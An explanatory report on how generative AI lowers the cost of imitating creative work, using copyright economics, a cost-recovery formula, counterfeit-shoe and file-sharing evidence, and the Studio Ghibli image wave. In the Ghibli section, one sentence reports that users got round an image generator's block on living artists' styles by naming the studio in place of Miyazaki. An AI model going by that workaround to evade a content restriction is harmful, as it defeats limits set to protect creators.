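# How generative AI changes the economics of imitation and the incentive to create originals

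## What counts as imitation, and which costs generative AI lowers

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, music or video on request, after training on very large collections of existing work. It imitates existing styles well, so a user can ask for a story in the style of a living novelist and get one almost immediately. The novelist usually has no legal claim against the result.

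Researchers have studied imitation for decades, mostly in markets for counterfeit goods and pirated recordings. Their main concern is that if imitators can cheaply take sales from a successful work, fewer people will pay to make new ones. How much this concern applies to generative AI depends on which kind of imitation it makes easier and whose costs it lowers.

### Why a novel is expensive and a copy of it is not

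An author spends months or years on a manuscript. A publisher that takes it on pays for editing, design, typesetting and printing, then for marketing and persuading shops to stock the book. Many books still fail, as de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) note in their survey of the economics, *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*. In this report, an original is a new work that someone paid to develop without knowing whether it would sell. The originator is the person or firm that paid, and the first-copy cost is the cost of making the work once, before any copy is sold.

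Someone who duplicates the finished book pays almost none of the first-copy cost, so they can charge a price too low for the originator to recover it. Copyright's traditional economic rationale starts from this problem. In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) state the premise that without exclusive rights, no rational actor would invest in such a costly and uncertain business. The evidence for this theory of why people create is weaker than its familiarity suggests. The legal scholar Dan Burk, in *Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do* (2023), calls the evidence that these rights supply the incentive "equivocal at best".

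### Four kinds of imitation

"Imitation" covers several practices that differ in what the imitator takes and in what the law has to say about it.

| Kind | What the imitator takes | Example with a novel | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | The work itself | A free e-book file on a sharing site | Copyright |
| Counterfeiting | The maker's name or mark | A stranger's thriller on sale under a famous author's name | Trademark |
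| Knockoff | The design of one particular product | A rival book with nearly the same cover, title and premise | Design rights or copyright, if the copy is close enough |
| Style imitation | A manner that runs through many works | A new story in the author's voice | Usually none |

These kinds of imitation can overlap. A counterfeit handbag is often a knockoff with a logo added, and a pirated disc in convincing packaging is also a counterfeit.

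Trademark law covers the names, logos and other signs buyers use to recognise who made a product. The owner can stop other sellers from using the sign in ways likely to confuse buyers. Copyright covers the work itself and gives the author control over reproducing it, distributing it and making derivative works, such as a translation or a film.

### Expression and style

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images, but not ideas, facts or styles. An author who claims that a new text infringes their copyright has to show that it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of their own.

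An imitation can come very close to an original without infringing copyright. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) print a short passage that ChatGPT-5.2 wrote in the manner of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, a novel about a father and son walking through a ruined America. In the passage, a woman and a boy reach a bridge over a creek "carrying nothing that could be named". The boy asks whether they are still going the right way, and she says yes, "because the word still mattered". A reader who knows the novel will recognize its style at once from the flat statements, the speech without quotation marks and the sudden gravity at the end of a plain sentence. Apart from style, the passage shares little more with the novel than an adult and a child on foot, which is an idea and so not protected by copyright. Liang and Lu write that such a text typically does not infringe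 under the usual doctrine. They would rather judge an output by whether the system could have produced it without the author's work.

Courts have not always applied this distinction strictly. As Cooper and colleagues point out, in the US case over Robin Thicke's song "Blurred Lines", the finding of similarity to Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" rested on groove and feel, although the songs have different melodies, lyrics and chords. The decision remains controversial, but it means that a musician who imitates a style takes on somewhat more legal risk than the general rule implies.

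Liang and Lu set out both sides of the dispute over whether the rule still makes sense. Critics argue that style is often the main source of a work's value, so leaving it unprotected lets close substitutes displace the people who developed it. Defenders answer that a right over style would be hard to define or enforce, and would give individual creators control over broad areas of style in which others need to work. The defenders have the stronger argument on definition, since nobody has proposed a convincing boundary around McCarthy's style that would leave his many human followers free to write. But the critics are right that circumstances have changed. Until recently an author's style had little legal protection and did not much need it, because anyone who wanted to publish a novel in that style had to do the work of writing one.

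### Three costs, and what they are now

Generative AI does little to lower the cost of copying an existing file, which has been almost zero since digitisation. The photocopier had made little difference to most books, because they were cheaper to buy than to copy, but computers and the internet made copying almost free and music piracy flourished. Burk observes that it is hard to see how any technology could push copying costs much lower.

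The cost of making a new work in an existing style has collapsed. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* gives an example price of about 2.5 cents for a picture and says a complex request may take up to two minutes.

Songs cost about as little to generate. In April 2026 the music service Suno offered up to 500 songs a month for $8 on an annual plan, or 1.6 cents each. Suno has since introduced models developed with Warner Music, BMG and Believe, and is retiring its earlier ones under a legal settlement with Warner (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). By November the equivalent plan cost $10 when billed monthly and allowed only 20 song downloads (CostBench, *Suno Free Plan 2026*, 2026), so a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays 50 cents per downloaded song. The download limit is contractual, and the monthly credits,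 which covered up to 500 songs in April, have not changed. Google's competing model, Lyria 3 Pro, costs 8 cents a song through the reseller OpenRouter (*Lyria 3 Pro Preview*) and produces songs up to about three minutes long (Google, *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*).

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best cost comparison for a novel. The study recruited writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, who would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Generating the same amount of text with an ordinary prompt cost $3. Fine-tuning the model first, by training it further on one author's complete works, brought the total to between $25 and $276 depending on the author, with a median of $81. The AI figures exclude the human work of steering and editing the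 text into a publishable book.

That omitted work appears to be shrinking too. The South African writer Coral Hart has published 371 titles, many of them romances, in about 20 months, or more than one every two days. Hart had previously written several dozen books in 14 years in publishing. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) describes the method. Hart sets out the concept, characters, style and chapter outlines, and AI models then draft the whole book in one sequence. At first, Hart had to prompt for one paragraph at a time. Further passes fix dropped plot threads and eyes that change colour, and a human proofreader does the final check.

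Passing a work off as someone else's is a separate expense, and generative AI lowers only part of it. Typing a famous name on a title page was always free, but the imitator also needed a plausible text to put under the name and risked getting caught. AI makes the text cheap but doesn't remove the risk, because the false name is still unlawful and the real author can still object to it. Hart's practice isn't passing off. The books appear under more than ten pen names, and Hart mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it, but a pen name is not another author's name. AI saves even less on physical goods, because a counterfeit watch still has to be made in a workshop.

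### Burk's argument: the originator's costs fall too

Burk disputes the view that falling costs are bad for originators, because generative AI lowers the first-copy cost, the cost of creating a work in the first place, which originators pay as well as imitators. Earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet, made copies cheap but left the work itself expensive to create, and intellectual property law developed to deal with that imbalance. There was no real need for copyright when scribes copied books by hand. Generative AI makes the work itself cheaper to create, so its maker needs less of an incentive to create it.

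Digitisation offers some evidence that cheaper creation can more than make up for easier copying, at least in the number of works produced. Bringing an album to market once cost roughly a million dollars, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, but a musician can now record on a phone and release the music through a streaming service. Piracy cut revenue over the same period, yet the number of new songs, books and films rose sharply.

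Burk's argument is weaker where making an original involves costs beyond execution. De Rassenfosse and colleagues distinguish the incentive to create from the incentive to develop and commercialise, and cheaper drafting does little for the second. Suppose a publisher spends $10,000 (a figure invented for this example) finding out what readers want, including losses on failed books, and $25,000 on having the successful one written. A rival who imitates that book pays only for the writing. If AI cuts the writing cost to $81 for both, using the before and after figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, the publisher's total falls from $35,000 to $10,081, a saving of about 70 percent, as Burk would predict. The rival's falls from $25,000 to $81. The publisher still has to recover the $10,000, but the cost of writing no longer keeps most rivals away. Burk's conclusion therefore holds best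 for works whose cost is mostly execution, such as background music or stock illustrations, and least well where finding the idea or the audience was the main expense.

Developing a style is an expense of this kind. The $81 model exists only because a novelist had already written the books it was trained on. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of an author's text they used for training and how often readers preferred the imitation, so having published little does not protect an author.

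In Burk's account, AI replaces some human creative labour outright, much as rayon replaced silk, and buyers then begin to pay a premium for work they regard as authentic. Burk does not promise that today's creators will be the ones who benefit. Trademark would become the useful branch of law because it can certify where a work came from, and copyright would matter less.

### How far the comparison with counterfeits goes

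Most of the measured evidence on imitation concerns fake goods, both deceptive counterfeits, which buyers take for genuine, and non-deceptive ones, which they know to be fake. Some of this evidence should also apply to imitations of style. Like a fake handbag, a style imitation gives the buyer some of the original's look at a fraction of the price. It also borrows a reputation, since asking for a story "in the style of" an author is only useful if that author has made the style valuable. Style imitations have also been lower in quality than the human alternative, at least for expert readers. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared excerpts from ordinarily prompted models with excerpts by trained writers, with both imitating the same award-winning author, readers with the same training favoured the human version by odds of six to one or more.

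Yet general readers in the same experiment preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, and experts preferred it afterward. After fine-tuning, experts chose the AI excerpt for quality 58 percent of the time and general readers 70 percent. The result shows that a cheap imitation need not be a poor one, a possibility that seldom arose in studies of fake handbags. But the excerpts were at most 450 words long, readers did not know which ones were AI-generated, and the human competitors were also imitators, so the result is not evidence that a machine can equal McCarthy.

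Customs officers can seize a counterfeit, but a style imitation is usually legal. People also buy fake designer bags partly so that others will see the logo, and an unlabelled story in McCarthy's style gives its owner no logo to show. Findings that depend on the logo, or on police and customs, therefore need a separate argument to apply to AI, while findings about how a cheap substitute affects sales need less justification.

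In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment, many writers who learned that they had preferred the AI text began to value writing less for how well it reads than for the process and intention behind it, which AI cannot imitate.

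## How an originator recovers the cost of a work, and when imitation prevents it

An author or publisher who pays for a new work must recover the cost from what it earns after release. Landes and Posner (1989) state in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* that an author will create a work only if the expected revenue, minus the cost of making copies, at least covers the cost of creating it. Imitators can prevent this by arriving early or by taking a large part of the profit. A short formula shows how early they can arrive and how much profit they can take before the originator can no longer recover the cost.

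### The investment condition

Suppose a book earns its originator a profit of P every year forever, after the costs of printing and selling it. Profit that arrives later is worth less today because the originator can't invest it in the meantime. At a yearly discount rate of r, all the future profits together are worth P/r today. For example, if the profit is $20,000 a year and the rate is 10 percent, the book is worth $200,000.

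Now let imitations arrive. The lead time, T, is the period in which the original sells before imitations reach the market. The retained share, s, is the originator's profit after imitation as a fraction of the profit before it. From time T onward the originator loses (1 − s)P a year, and at that moment the whole stream of losses is worth (1 − s)P/r. Seen from the day of release the losses are further off and so weigh less, by a factor of e^(−rT), where e is the constant 2.718 used in continuous discounting. Subtracting them from P/r gives the value of the book with imitation. The investment pays if that value is at least the first-copy cost, F:

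(P/r) × [1 − (1 − s)e^(−rT)] ≥ F

If the first-copy cost is $100,000, half of what the book would be worth without imitation, an originator with a two-year lead has to keep about 39 percent of the yearly profit after imitations appear to recover that cost. With a lead of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, the originator has to keep 49 percent. But if AI also cuts the first-copy cost to $60,000, the originator with the five-week lead needs to keep only 29 percent, less than was needed with a two-year lead at the old cost. The table shows results for two more first-copy costs.

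| First-copy cost | Smallest s, two-year lead | Smallest s, five-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| $100,000 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| $60,000 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 0.09 |

Losing most of a two-year lead does limited damage here, because a book that earns the same amount every year makes only 18 percent of its total value in the first two years. Cutting the lead again, from five weeks to two days, would only raise the share of earnings the originator must keep after imitation from 49 to 50 percent. An originator who kept nothing after imitation would need a lead of almost seven years to recover $100,000.

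Landes and Posner thought that faddish works might need copyright less than others, since their creators have the market to themselves while demand is strong. That holds only while imitators need months to respond. If interest in a song halves every eight months, the song earns about 90 percent of its value within two years but only 11 percent within five weeks. A musician whose song others can imitate within days has therefore lost the head start that used to protect short-lived hits.

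Generative AI can lower the first-copy cost (F), the share of profit the originator keeps after imitators enter (s) and the lead time before they do (T), so its effect on the incentive to invest depends on how far each one falls. Suppose a book has a two-year lead, its originator keeps 39 percent of the yearly profit after that, and it just breaks even at a first-copy cost of $100,000. If the lead shrinks to five weeks and nothing else changes, the book is worth about $79,000, and the first-copy cost has to fall by 21 percent for the originator to break even. If the retained share also drops to 20 percent, the book is worth less than $42,000, and the cost has to fall by 58 percent. The yearly profit may also fall because, as Landes and Posner point out, demand for any one work falls as the number of competing works grows.

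Even without legal protection, practical obstacles used to keep T long and s high. According to Landes and Posner, a copy might be worse than the original, the copier might have costs such as retyping the text, and making copies took time. In 1989 they already considered these obstacles weak for printed books, and argued that faster copying had increased the need for copyright. Now that AI has made style imitation cheap too, the remaining obstacle is the difference in quality or appeal between the imitation and the original, which helps determine s. The next section covers measurements of this difference.

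### When only some works succeed

So far the originator has known in advance what the book will earn, but many books fail. Suppose one book in four succeeds and the other three earn nothing. The originator spends $400,000 for every success. If the lead time and retained share stay the same, a success has to earn four times as much as before, or $80,000 a year.

An imitator who waits to see what sells has no failures to pay for. Landes and Posner observe that uncertainty therefore discourages originators in two ways. Originators need a wide margin on their successes to cover their failures, and that margin makes the successes more attractive to copy.

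Michele Boldrin and David Levine, economists who want to abolish both patents and copyright, argue in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* that copying only proven hits makes no business sense. The imitator has to wait until a song has sold millions, and by then its maker has earned a great deal. According to a commentary on the economics website Econlib, however, a book is easy to copy long before its publisher knows whether it is popular, so publishing without copyright becomes "a game in which it pays to wait".

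Which of them is right depends on how quickly a hit earns its money. Boldrin and Levine's answer works for a song that makes most of its profit in one season, but it works poorly for a textbook or a children's classic that sells steadily for decades, because most of the book's profit is still to come when its success becomes obvious.

AI also gives imitators less reason to wait. At Chakrabarty and colleagues' median cost of $81 a novel, an imitator could produce imitations of all four works in the example for $324 and see which one sells. Three of the four would be wasted, but they would cost only $243.

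Cheaper creation helps originators with the same problem. At a first-copy cost of $60,000, four attempts cost $240,000 instead of $400,000. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, explains why this saving matters most where success is hard to predict. If publishers could tell good prospects from bad ones, they would already be making every promising work, and lower costs would add only marginal ones. To the extent that they can't, some of the additional works will succeed.

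### Incentive and access

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect free markets to invest too little in invention: invention is risky, inventors capture only part of the value they create, and an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it. The obvious remedy is to let firms capture more of the value of their inventions, but Arrow saw that the more they capture, the less other people use those inventions.

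The same conflict arises with books. A reader who would pay $3 for an e-book priced at $10 goes without it, although one more copy would cost the publisher almost nothing. The high price pays for writing the book but keeps some people from reading it. In work on patents published in 1969, William Nordhaus treated the length of protection as the variable to adjust. Each extra year strengthens the incentive to invent but delays when everyone can use the invention freely.

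Landes and Posner argue that copyright should maximise the benefit from additional works minus the loss from restricted access and the cost of running the system. Unlike Arrow, they account for the way new works borrow from old ones, as when novelists reuse plots and character types or composers reuse chord progressions. Stronger copyright raises s and T for the author of an existing work, but it also raises F for the next author, who has to search for conflicts, disguise the borrowing or pay for a licence. Beyond some level of protection, the increase in F outweighs the gains in s and T, and fewer works appear. This risk would be acute with a legal right over style.

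Exclusive rights restrict access to works, so they are justified only when they lead to works that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Falling first-copy costs change this tradeoff. Lutes argues that if AI-generated works are cheap enough to make, copyright in them would restrict access without adding a useful incentive. According to the same volume, how far the problem of recovering costs persists for such works is largely unstudied.

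### The case for lead time and first sale

Some economists believe that most originators would recover their costs without exclusive rights. *Was Napster Right?* (Clement, 2002) recounts Arnold Plant's 1934 argument that authors can earn money from their books without a copyright monopoly. Plant drew on a British royal commission of the 1870s, which heard that English authors sometimes earned more from American publishers than from royalties at home, although their books had no copyright in the United States. Boldrin and Levine explain these payments by lead time. An American publisher bought the manuscript before the book came out in Britain, then flooded the market with cheap copies before rivals could reprint it. Readers gained too, since *A Christmas Carol* sold for six cents in America and about $2.50 in England.

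Liebowitz (2016), in *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island?*, examined records of American publishers' payments to British authors and concluded instead that the authors received little or nothing until the leading publishers agreed not to compete with one another. Even then, many received nothing, and the rest received considerably less than they would have under copyright. If Liebowitz is right, the payments depended more on a cartel than on lead time, and modern competition law would forbid such a cartel.

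*Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine, 2002) models a market without copyright, in which a creator owns the first copy of a work and sells it. The buyer can enjoy the copy or use it to make others, and anyone who buys one of those can do the same. Copying takes time, so copies are scarce at first and sell at a high price. The first buyer will therefore pay the creator the present value of all the income that later copies will bring. The creator makes the work if this price at least covers the cost of creating it.

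In the model, faster copying never drives the first-sale price to zero, because only one copy exists in the opening period and impatient buyers will pay something to have it early. The price can even rise if demand is elastic, meaning that a 10 percent price cut raises sales by more than 10 percent. Cheap and rapid copying then increases total revenue and makes the first copy more valuable.

Clement collected other economists' reactions to the theory. Robert Lucas thought the mathematics correct and asked only where the theory applies. Benjamin Klein objected to the assumption of elastic demand, because if it held for recorded music, record companies would already price CDs as low as they could. Paul Romer said the right of first sale "would truly be an empty promise" for a drug company, because anyone who bought a single pill could analyse it and start manufacturing the drug. Robert Solow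 asked what happens as the time between invention and copying shrinks, and whether uncertainty about success changes the result. Boldrin and Levine had left uncertainty out of the 2002 model, but they later told Clement that their results broadly hold under uncertainty if creators can sell some of the risk to others. They also concede that competition may fail where the initial cost is large and indivisible, and suggest raising the money through advance orders or lotteries.

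Generative AI makes Solow's question about the shrinking interval practical, and it exposes a further difficulty with first sale. In Boldrin and Levine's model, the creator earns money from copying because every copy descends from one that the creator sold. Someone who asks an AI system for a story in an author's manner need not buy anything from the author, so the author has no sale through which to charge for the imitation. Landes and Posner describe a similar mechanism in academic publishing, where a journal can charge more because readers value being able to photocopy its articles. This works only if the copier starts from a copy that somebody bought. An AI developer's payment for training material could play the same role, and a later section examines such payments. Style imitation may also displace fewer sales than the copying in the model, because Boldrin and Levine assume that each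 copy is a perfect substitute for the first, whereas some readers will still want the author's own book.

*Against Intellectual Monopoly* uses the 9/11 Commission's report as a modern test of lead time. The report was a US government document, so it had no copyright. The publisher W. W. Norton began selling it for $10 on the day of its release in July 2004. A rival edition followed about two weeks later, and people downloaded an estimated 6.9 million free copies. Norton still sold about 1.1 million copies, and other publishers estimated its profit at about a dollar per copy.

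A short lead can be worth a lot of money when demand is intense and immediate. Norton's profit of about $1 million would pay for ten works at the first-copy cost of $100,000 used above. But Norton hadn't paid anyone to write the report, and it knew before printing that the public wanted it. Norton could also call its edition "authorized" and kept selling after the rival appeared, so some of the profit came from a high retained share. The case is good evidence that a publisher can profit from printing a famous text without copyright, but much weaker evidence that a publisher would pay for ten unknown texts in the hope that one became famous.

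An originator's lead over imitators reduces both the need for exclusive rights and the harm those rights do. Boldrin and Levine hold that ideas spread slowly, that being first is valuable and that secrecy often protects an invention better than a patent. *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, a 2008 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees but adds that for the same reasons patents are less harmful than they seem, since inventors would have had considerable market power without them. Where AI shortens the lead, exclusive rights therefore become both more useful to originators and more restrictive for everyone else.

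### Creators who do not work for the money

Many people create without expecting to recover their costs. Lucas doubted that anyone would stop writing and recording songs if music copyright were not enforced. The investment condition still holds, because other rewards reduce the amount that sales have to cover. In Clement's example, a book takes a year to write, and the writer could have earned $30,000 elsewhere in that time, so the book's cost is $30,000. If the writer would give up $20,000 of that for the satisfaction of writing it, the book needs to bring in only $10,000.

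Some of the other rewards are indirect income. Landes and Posner mention the professor whose publications lead to a higher salary and the expert whose book brings in consulting work. A rival text does not directly take these rewards away, and the custom against plagiarism helps to ensure that the author gets the credit. AI imitation may weaken the link between a work and credit for its author, because a reader who enjoys a story in an author's style without knowing whose style it is gives the author neither money nor recognition.

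Non-financial motives can lead creators to contribute their own effort, but they cover little else that a work requires. De Rassenfosse and colleagues observe that some people write novels they never publish, but when a studio films a script, the camera crew expects wages however much the screenwriter loves the story. Lutes similarly distinguishes recording artists, who may care most about control over their work and its integrity, from record labels, which respond more to money. According to the same volume, copying can deprive creators of "both the incentives and the means" to produce. A strong enough non-financial motive replaces the lost incentive, but the work still needs funding.

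AI lowers the cost of producing some works. A novelist who can get an adequate edit and a cover image for a few dollars may not need a publisher's money, and a songwriter may not need a studio. Creators still have to pay rent while they work, so working unpaid is easier for people with savings, another job or a project that fits into their evenings.

### Where investment fails

An originator can cover a shortfall in sales with income that imitators cannot easily take. Red Hat, a company that sells a version of the free Linux operating system, charged $59.95 for its package in 2002 while a rival charged $16 for the same software. Boldrin and Levine report that Red Hat sold many more packages than the rival, and suggest that customers preferred to get help from the people who had written the program. Musicians can earn this kind of income from concerts, and authors from paid talks. In the worked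 example, the originator with a five-week lead, a retained share of 20 percent and an unchanged first-copy cost of $100,000 is about $58,000 short. Earning another $5,800 a year from talks, for as long as the book earns money, would close the gap.

An originator can recover the cost of a work despite a short lead over imitators if readers stay loyal, or despite readers switching to imitations if the work was cheap to make. The originator fails to recover it when the first copy is expensive to make even with AI, imitations appear quickly and take most of the profit, and the work brings in no other income.

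Foreign news reporting comes close to meeting all of these conditions. An AI system can draft an article about Sudan, but it doesn't make sending a reporter there any cheaper. Copyright does not cover the facts, so a rival can publish them within minutes. Boldrin and Levine, writing in the 2000s, expected the reporting to continue because advertisers would pay for readers, and because impatient customers pay Reuters and Bloomberg to get news early. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that an AI model can reword a newspaper's content and so divert demand from the newspaper. Readers who get the news that way don't see the newspaper's advertisements, so it loses advertising income as well as sales. Traders may keep paying to get news a few minutes early, but they have little reason to pay for a report on a famine that doesn't affect markets.

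## How imitations take sales from originals and advertise them

Imitation affects an originator's retained share in two opposite ways. The substitution effect is the sales the original loses because buyers choose the imitation instead. The exposure effect is the sales it gains because imitations make it better known. If exposure outweighs substitution, the retained share can exceed one, and imitation makes the original a better investment.

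### Why a count of fakes does not measure lost sales

Suppose street sellers sell 1,000 fakes of a $500 handbag for $40 each. Most people who pay $40 for a handbag would never have paid $500, so valuing every fake at the price of the genuine bag, for a total of $500,000, overstates the maker's loss. If only 50 of the buyers would otherwise have bought the genuine bag, the substitution effect is 50 bags, or $25,000. If seeing the fakes also leads 70 other people to buy a genuine bag, the maker sells 20 more bags than it would have without any fakes.

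Both numbers depend on what people would have done if there had been no fakes, which nobody can observe. Comparing brands doesn't solve the problem, because counterfeiters prefer to copy brands that sell well. Popular brands would have both high sales and many fakes even if every fake harmed them.

### Fake shoes in China

A fair test of how fakes affect a brand's sales needs fakes that arrive for reasons unrelated to the brand's prospects. *Counterfeiters* (Qian 2011) uses such a case from the Chinese shoe industry. In the early 1990s the government's product-quality agency spent about 11 percent of its resources on monitoring footwear. Accidents with substandard food, drugs, gas and other products then led the agency to concentrate on more dangerous goods, and from 1995 footwear received 2 percent. The typical brand had no recorded fakes before the change. Afterward, counterfeiters sold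 an average of about 857,000 fake pairs per brand each year.

Qian collected the sales records of 31 brands from 1993 to 2004, divided into high-end, middle and low-end lines. The change in policy exposed some brands to counterfeiting more than others. Brands now had to track down counterfeiters themselves and work with the agency to shut them down, so it helped to know its officials. Qian measured these connections by how many working days a brand waited for a routine quality certificate. The waits ranged from 31 to 303 days. They were shorter where managers and officials had studied or worked in the same places, but were almost unrelated to a brand's size, sales or quality. After 1995, brands with longer waits tended to have more fakes, and six brands had no fakes at all.

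Qian then used the policy change and the brands' connections to predict counterfeiting, and estimated how sales responded to the predicted part. Economists call such predictors instruments. The method would fail if good connections also helped a brand sell shoes in some other way, but the weak relation between waiting times and sales makes that less likely.

| Tier | Average price | Change in pairs sold after fakes arrived | Rough retained share |
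|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | $43 | +63% | 1.63 |
| Middle | $27 | No significant change | About 1 |
| Low-end | $17 | −53% | 0.47 |

Qian's explanation is that the fakes were close substitutes only for the cheapest genuine shoes. Counterfeiters copied the look of every tier, but they always used synthetic leather or rubber and had no access to the advanced machinery genuine producers imported from Italy. Someone considering a $17 pair lost little by buying the fake. Buyers considering a $43 pair wanted quality that the fake didn't have, but they might have learned of the brand by seeing fakes on other people's feet.

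Fakes raised high-end sales most for the brands buyers knew least about, as we would expect if fakes work as advertising. High-end sales roughly doubled for brands not yet on the official list of renowned trademarks, but rose by only about 26 percent for brands already on it. The effect was also larger for dress shoes and women's high boots, which people buy partly to keep up with fashion, and for shoes designed for the young. The gain in high-end sales was largest just after the fakes arrived and faded after several years, possibly because some buyers blamed the brand for the poor quality of the fakes. The losses in the lower tiers lasted longer.

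The retained shares in the table are rough because they count pairs of shoes, whereas the investment condition in the previous section depends on profit. At the high end, the number of pairs sold rose by 63 percent, but the value of sales rose by only 50 percent. If the difference reflects lower prices, each pair brought in about 8 percent less. If a $43 pair costs $34 to make, an 8 percent price cut reduces the profit on it from $9 to about $5.56. The brand would then earn almost exactly the same profit as before, even with 63 percent more pairs sold, and the retained share would be about 1 instead of 1.63. At the low end, sales value fell by the same 53 percent as the number of pairs, so 0.47 is a better guide to profit there.

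The gain in high-end sales was also too small to make up for the loss in low-end sales. Before 1995, high-end lines accounted for about 14 percent of sales and low-end lines for 32 percent. With that mix, a 50 percent rise in high-end sales adds 7 percent to a brand's revenue, and a 53 percent fall in low-end sales removes 17 percent. A brand that kept the same range would have lost about a tenth of its revenue, which gave brands a reason to improve their shoes.

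Qian's results come from one industry at an unusual time, when Chinese consumers were choosing among many new brands they knew little about and some first learned of their favourite brands through fakes. Qian found a similar pattern in laboratory experiments in the United States, where people who had seen counterfeit shoes reported how likely they were to buy the genuine ones. This suggests that the effect is not peculiar to China, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than purchases. The Chinese records cover only the fakes that the brands or the agency discovered. The most important limit for other markets is that the fakes were always worse than the best originals, so the study cannot show what happens to a high-end product when the imitation is as good.

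In ethnographic research that Qian cites, Gosline found that some people used counterfeit handbags as trial versions, and that more than 40 percent of those who bought a fake eventually bought the real one. This figure doesn't measure the exposure effect, because some of these people would have bought the real bag anyway, perhaps sooner. Measuring the effect would require comparing them with similar people who never had the chance to buy a fake.

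### The dispute over file-sharing and music

A pirated song sounds much like a purchased one, so music lacks the quality gap that protected sales of the expensive shoes. Piracy still advertises the musician, because the listener usually knows whose song it is. Economists have disagreed for two decades about whether piracy lost more sales than this exposure gained.

Rob and Waldfogel (2006) surveyed American undergraduates and found that each album they downloaded reduced their purchases by about 0.2 albums. At that rate, counting every download as a lost sale overstates the loss fivefold. Qian, in a summary of this literature, notes that students also gained from the lower price. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) matched download records to album sales and reported an effect that they could not distinguish from zero, though Qian describes their conclusion as a positive effect. Several economists,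 including Liebowitz, found that file-sharing reduced sales.

Studies of music downloading disagree about its effect on sales partly because people who love music both download and buy a lot of it, just as popular shoe brands attract both customers and counterfeiters. Comparing heavy and light downloaders can therefore make downloading look harmless when it isn't. Comparing albums can mislead for a different reason. If downloads make one album better known and its new fans buy it instead of another, the first album gains but the music industry as a whole doesn't.

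Exposure from copying may also increase sales of a different product. Mortimer and colleagues (2010), whom Qian also cites, found that unauthorised copying raised revenue from live performances. A band that earns most of its money from concerts may therefore gain overall when listeners share its albums, while a songwriter who doesn't perform has no concert revenue to offset the lost sales.

Even a low rate of substitution can reduce sales substantially when copies are plentiful. At a rate of 0.2 lost sales per download, a student who downloads five albums buys one fewer. The rate should fall as people download more, because they presumably download the albums they want most first, but the total loss can still grow.

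### How AI can remove both protections

Fake shoes advertised a brand because they had its name on them. An AI-written story in the manner of Cormac McCarthy need not mention him. The user who requested it already knew his name, so the request brings him no new attention. Only other readers can discover him through the story, and they need a label or a recognisable style to lead them to his novels.

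Users also tend to request styles they know, so AI imitation is likely to concentrate on famous originators. Qian found that famous brands gained the least from exposure. A little-known illustrator would benefit more from having their name on thousands of imitations, but few people would think to request that illustrator's style.

AI can close the quality gap too. The counterfeiters in Qian's study couldn't make good boots without machinery they couldn't buy, but a model needs no new equipment to move from imitating a formulaic thriller to imitating a prize-winning novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers already favor fine-tuned imitations in short passages. If expensive works can be imitated as well as cheap ones, they lose the protection that high-end shoes had. Their retained share could then fall toward the 0.47 of the low-end shoes, or lower if the imitations don't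 name their sources, since even the low-end shoes got some advertising from the fakes.

That extrapolates from shoes to books and assumes that readers treat a good imitation as a replacement, although some will still want the author's own book. Evidence from actual markets is still sparse, but in two episodes the effect on the original depended heavily on whether the imitation met the same need.

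### The wave of Studio Ghibli images

Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*, is a favourable test of the exposure effect because people used its name when they shared the imitations. In late March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users began turning photographs and memes into scenes resembling the studio's films. According to Fortune (2025), the tool blocked requests for the style of a living artist but permitted "broader studio styles". Users could get something close to the style of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's living co-founder, by naming Ghibli instead.

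*An insult to life itself* (Benton, Choi and Luo, 2025) counted 129,000 social media posts about "Ghibli AI" between March 21 and April 8. Searches for the phrase rose by 900 percent after the release. Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by about six to one, although joy was the emotion the researchers' software identified most often. "Ghibli" also appears on Google's list of trending American searches for 2025, reproduced in Ticong's *From AI Barbie to Squid Game 3*. The imitations drew attention to the studio's name, but these figures don't show whether anyone went on to watch its films.

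A restored version of Miyazaki's *Princess Mononoke* opened on about 330 North American IMAX screens on March 26, just as the wave of images was starting. Anime Hunch reports that it took $3.87 million in three days, more than the film's entire American run in 1999. But that run began in only eight cinemas and earned about $2.4 million in total, so it was easy to beat. The distributor must also have restored the film and booked the screens well before the wave began. The images may have sold some tickets, but nobody can tell how many from the total.

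Animation Magazine (2025) printed a statement in which an executive at GKIDS, the distributor, praised audiences for valuing a hand-drawn film at a time when "technology tries to replicate humanity". This suggests that imitation might also help an original by giving people a reason to seek out the authentic version. But this was a marketing statement, and GKIDS would probably have welcomed a strong opening in similar terms whatever had caused it.

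Viewing figures from Netflix, which streams the films in most countries outside the United States, are a better test because the films were available before, during and after the wave. Netflix (2025) reported about 6 million views each for *Spirited Away* and *Howl's Moving Castle* in the first half of 2025. *The Most Watched Studio Ghibli Movies on Netflix* (Robinson) gives each film about 40 million views from 2023 to 2025, an average of 6.7 million per half-year, so viewing in the half-year of the wave was slightly below average. If the images had raised viewing by 63 percent from April to June, as fakes did for high-end shoes, each film would have had nearly 9 million views in that half-year. A six-month total could still hide a rise lasting a week or two, and these figures leave out American viewers, cinema tickets and merchandise.

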